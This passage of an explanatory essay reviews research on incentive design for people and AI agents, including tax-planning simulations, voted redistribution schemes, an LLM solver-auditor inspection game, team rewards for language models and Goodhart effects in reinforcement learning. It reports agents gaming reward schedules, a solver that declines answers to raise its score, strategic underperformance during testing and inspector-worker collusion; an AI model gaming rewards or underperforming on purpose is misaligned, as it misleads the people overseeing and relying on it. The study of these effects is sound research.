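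High earners also learned to game the tax by moving income between years. The planner had set its highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates on high incomes. Suppose the rate is 60 percent on the first 160 coins a year and 20 percent on the rest. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 192 in tax. If it earns nothing in the first year and 320 in the second, it pays 128. Zheng and colleagues didn't see this under a tax modelled on the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income and concentrating income in one year would increase the tax.

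The planner's gains are measured after this avoidance, since the agents were gaming the schedule while the planner searched. A simulation can therefore expose a loophole before anyone applies the scheme to real people, but only if the simulation includes it. These agents could delay building a house, but they could not hide income or move abroad. Zheng and colleagues describe the results as not ready for real policy. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the planner's rates reached 80 percent for people on lower incomes, which voters would be unlikely to accept.

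### Schemes that people vote for

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) scored schemes by votes instead of choosing a formula for welfare. Four people played a public goods game for ten rounds. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received between 2 and 10, depending on the group. Players' contributions were multiplied by 1.6 to form a pot, and the scheme determined how to divide it.

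Training a planner directly on people would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. The planner learned to win these virtual players' votes. New groups of real people then played under two schemes and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

| Rival scheme | How it divides the pot | Vote for the AI's scheme |
|---|---|---|
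| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By share of own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| AI trained on "rational" players | Mostly to poorer players, if coins are unequal | 57.2% |

The AI's scheme rewarded players mainly for the share of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian scheme when players' starting amounts were most unequal.

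The last row shows how much the choice of simulated agents can matter. The planner in that row was trained with simulated rational players, who maximised their own earnings, and it learned to favour the poorer majority. When real people played, the richest player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players lost out too. With equal starting coins, the two AI schemes were almost equally popular, so the rational model was adequate for that simpler case.

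### An inspector with incentives of its own

Becker's condition for a fine takes the chance of detection as given. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider what happens when the inspector also responds to incentives. Suppose neglecting a ticket saves Ana 1 dollar but costs her 5 dollars if she is caught. Ben earns 5 dollars for each neglected ticket he finds, and each check takes effort worth 1 dollar to him. If Ben checks often, Ana stops neglecting tickets. Ben then finds nothing and stops checking, so Ana starts neglecting tickets again.

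The only equilibrium is a mixture in which Ana neglects one ticket in five and Ben checks one in five. In general,

$$\text{share done properly} = \frac{R - k}{R + m}, \qquad \text{share checked} = \frac{g}{F},$$

where $R$ is the inspector's reward for a catch, $k$ the cost of a check, $m$ the penalty for a false accusation, $g$ the gain from neglect and $F$ the loss from being caught. Doubling Ana's fine to 10 dollars halves the number of checks and leaves neglect at 20 percent. Doubling Ben's reward halves neglect instead. (It also gives Ben a reason to let Ana neglect tickets and split the reward with her.)

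Agents that learn gradually may never settle into this mixture. Agarwal and colleagues therefore argue for continually adjusting the rewards as the agents adapt, so that the work stays good and checks stay rare. They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, could write a test meant to expose a bug.

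The designer's score $W$ was 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a bug it caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed bug. In each of 80 rounds, an outer program chose one of eight reward tables, trained the solver and then the auditor on it, and estimated $W$ on held-out problems. The program became more likely to choose tables that had scored well, but it kept trying tables whose scores were still uncertain.

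On a separate evaluation, the share of all responses that were wrong programs fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent. Three versions with fixed rewards finished between 59.8 and 62.2 percent. One of them used a reward table that the outer program eventually rated among the best, so switching between tables may have mattered more than finding a single good one. But Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so some of the gap could come from luck in training.

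### Rewards for a team that takes turns

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, chose a reward formula from theory instead of searching for one. Their language models work in sequence, each building on earlier output, and the last model's answer counts as the team's. Agent $i$ receives

$$R_i = -\ell_i + \frac{\rho}{n}C - P\,\mathbf{1}[C < B] + \gamma\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cost of its work, $C$ the team's score, $n$ the number of agents, $B$ the score needed for success, $P$ the penalty for falling short and $c_i$ the score of the agent's own output. The constants $\rho$ and $\gamma$ set the size of the shared reward and of a personal bonus, which is largest when both the agent and the team do well.

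Liang and colleagues prove that if $\rho$, $\gamma$ and $P$ are large enough, there is only one equilibrium in which every agent's choice is best given what the earlier agents did, and in that equilibrium all agents contribute. The proof requires, among other conditions, that $\rho/n$ exceed every agent's cost of producing slightly higher quality. The shared reward alone then makes effort worthwhile for the last agent, whose output is the team's answer. The bonus matters more for earlier agents, whose work helps only if later agents use it.

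They tested a team of Llama 3.1 8B, the much smaller SmolLM2 1.7B and Qwen3 8B, working in that order. When each model could read only the previous one's output, the scheme raised accuracy from 79 to 93 percent on grade-school maths problems and from 72 to 78 percent on a general knowledge test. Qwen alone, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 92 percent in maths, so most of that gain only recovered what the team had lost by working together. On general knowledge, the team beat the best single model, which scored 70 percent.

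The comparison switches the whole mechanism on or off, so it can't separate the effect of this formula from that of simpler training on the team's score. The incentive also didn't make up for a weak final model. With SmolLM2 last, maths accuracy was between 61 and 72 percent for every order of the earlier models and either amount of shared information.

### Watching for divergence

A manager without a simulator can still look for divergence while the scheme is running. The most direct way is to measure the goal separately, in a way that affects nobody's pay, for example by phoning a random sample of customers a month after their tickets closed. The sample must be large enough to detect a change. If the share of solved problems falls from 90 to 80 percent, a sample of 20 customers will include two fewer solved problems on average, which could easily be chance. In a sample of 200, the difference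 is about 20, which is much less likely to be chance.

A check becomes less independent once the designer uses it to choose between schemes, as fresh runs with the repaired Overcooked reward showed. Agarwal and colleagues partly avoided this problem by reporting results from a different evaluation than the one that guided their search.

With such a check in place, the manager can raise the incentive in steps. Suppose Ana has ten hours to divide between tickets and write-ups. Her pay depends on a measure that counts each hour on tickets twice and each hour on write-ups once, but an hour on write-ups is worth twice as much to customers as an hour on tickets. Her cost of effort is half the sum of the squared hours on each task, as in Baker's model.

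| Rate of pay | Hours on tickets | Hours on write-ups | Paid measure | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

While Ana has spare hours, a higher pay rate leads her to do more of both tasks. Once her day is full, she can raise the paid measure only by moving hours from write-ups to tickets, which hurts customers. The manager should stop raising the rate near 3.3. The paid measure gives little warning because it keeps rising, but the phone calls would show the decline.

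Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in small simulated environments such as grids and decision trees. They paired a true reward with proxies at varying distances from it and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. They explain this geometrically, as in the table. Optimisation improves both rewards until it reaches a limit on what the agent can do. It then has to change direction, and the new direction can lower the true reward.

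They also developed a rule for stopping training that provably avoids the fall. Such a rule can work without observing the true reward, but the designer has to know roughly how far the proxy can point away from it. A manager who doesn't know what the ticket count leaves out would still need the phone calls.

Karwowski and colleagues studied single agents, but a group can fail more suddenly. If three agents each pass on one more hard ticket, the engineers' queue can suddenly become overloaded. Stopping also doesn't necessarily undo the damage, as the Haifa day-care centres found after withdrawing their fine. Small steps are still sensible, but even a small step can do harm.

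It is important to test agents together before an incentive scheme takes effect. Zheng and colleagues found that a tax on the highest earner reduced the incomes of the least skilled agents, because the high earner bought less wood and stone from them. Saez's formula needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. A standard estimate from the simulation's data was 0.87, but the formula gave the best results with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to interactions that the formula leaves out. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes larger simulated economies in which policymakers could test taxes and regulations for this kind of side effect.

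### The outer search has a target too

All of these methods depend on the designer's score $W$, and a search that optimises $W$ can exploit its flaws just as Ana exploits a ticket count. For example, Agarwal and colleagues' solver gave wrong programs for 56.8 percent of 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark outside its training mixture, compared with 84 percent for the version with the simplest fixed reward. But the solver declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems than that version, and it scored lower on the designer's scale than the untrained model.

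Agarwal and colleagues respond that the values in $W$ need recalibrating for harder problems. That is reasonable, but it implies that the values were a stand-in for what they wanted. A user who needs working programs would score the same solver differently from a user who mainly fears wrong programs.

The best reply to the objection is that $W$ can be a much more expensive measure than the one used to set the agents' pay. The manager can't afford to have a specialist recheck every ticket, but could pay one to recheck 200 tickets under each of five schemes. The search may also be less likely to exploit an error in $W$, because choosing among eight reward tables leaves fewer ways to do so than letting an agent choose any behaviour. However, the AI Economist's planner could combine rates across many brackets, so this second point applies less to it.

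Agents in a test may not behave like those in use, and this objection is harder to answer. Koster and colleagues' rational players led to a scheme that real people liked less. Simulated players that imitate people learn from behaviour under old schemes, so they may be wrong about how people would behave under a new one. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a partial solution, in which researchers train a scheme on simulated players, try it on real people, retrain the simulated players on the results, and repeat. This process began with a random scheme and, after about seven cycles, produced one that was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people.

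For AI agents, a designer can sometimes test the same model that will do the work, which removes one source of error. But the test still has to include realistic customers, rivals and opportunities to cheat. Agents that know about the test may also behave strategically. If Ana learns that the manager is comparing rates, she can work badly at low rates to get a higher one. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that the training process does not guarantee protection against participants who try to influence the final scheme this way.

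### Markets run by AI agents

These difficulties matter for proposals to coordinate AI agents through markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine agents that trade data, computing time and services on behalf of their users, possibly in a currency of their own. Governments could direct some of these markets towards agreed "missions", such as slowing climate change. Software could verify results and carry out contracts.

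The proposal assumes that each agent can be credited according to its contribution. If one agent answers a user with help from three others, the market should pass payment back along the chain according to how useful each was. That requires estimating how good the answer would have been without each helper, and the difficulty of making such estimates also limits difference rewards outside a simulation.

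Tomašev and colleagues also expect agents to be easier to align with a clear mission than with human values in general. They acknowledge that agents may hack the rewards, and call for careful design of objectives and credit. They add that markets allow quick corrections when agents misbehave. The trade in HFC-23 credits is a reason for doubt, because its mission was clear but the board's eventual correction did not change existing crediting periods.

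Tomašev and colleagues suggest first testing agents for riskier uses in a sandbox sealed off from the human economy. Such a test could reveal price-fixing or a sudden crash without hurting anyone. But they say a completely sealed market would be useless in practice, because agents eventually have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. A sealed test can only simulate those people, so its results depend on how realistically the simulated customers notice faulty products, complain and switch sellers.
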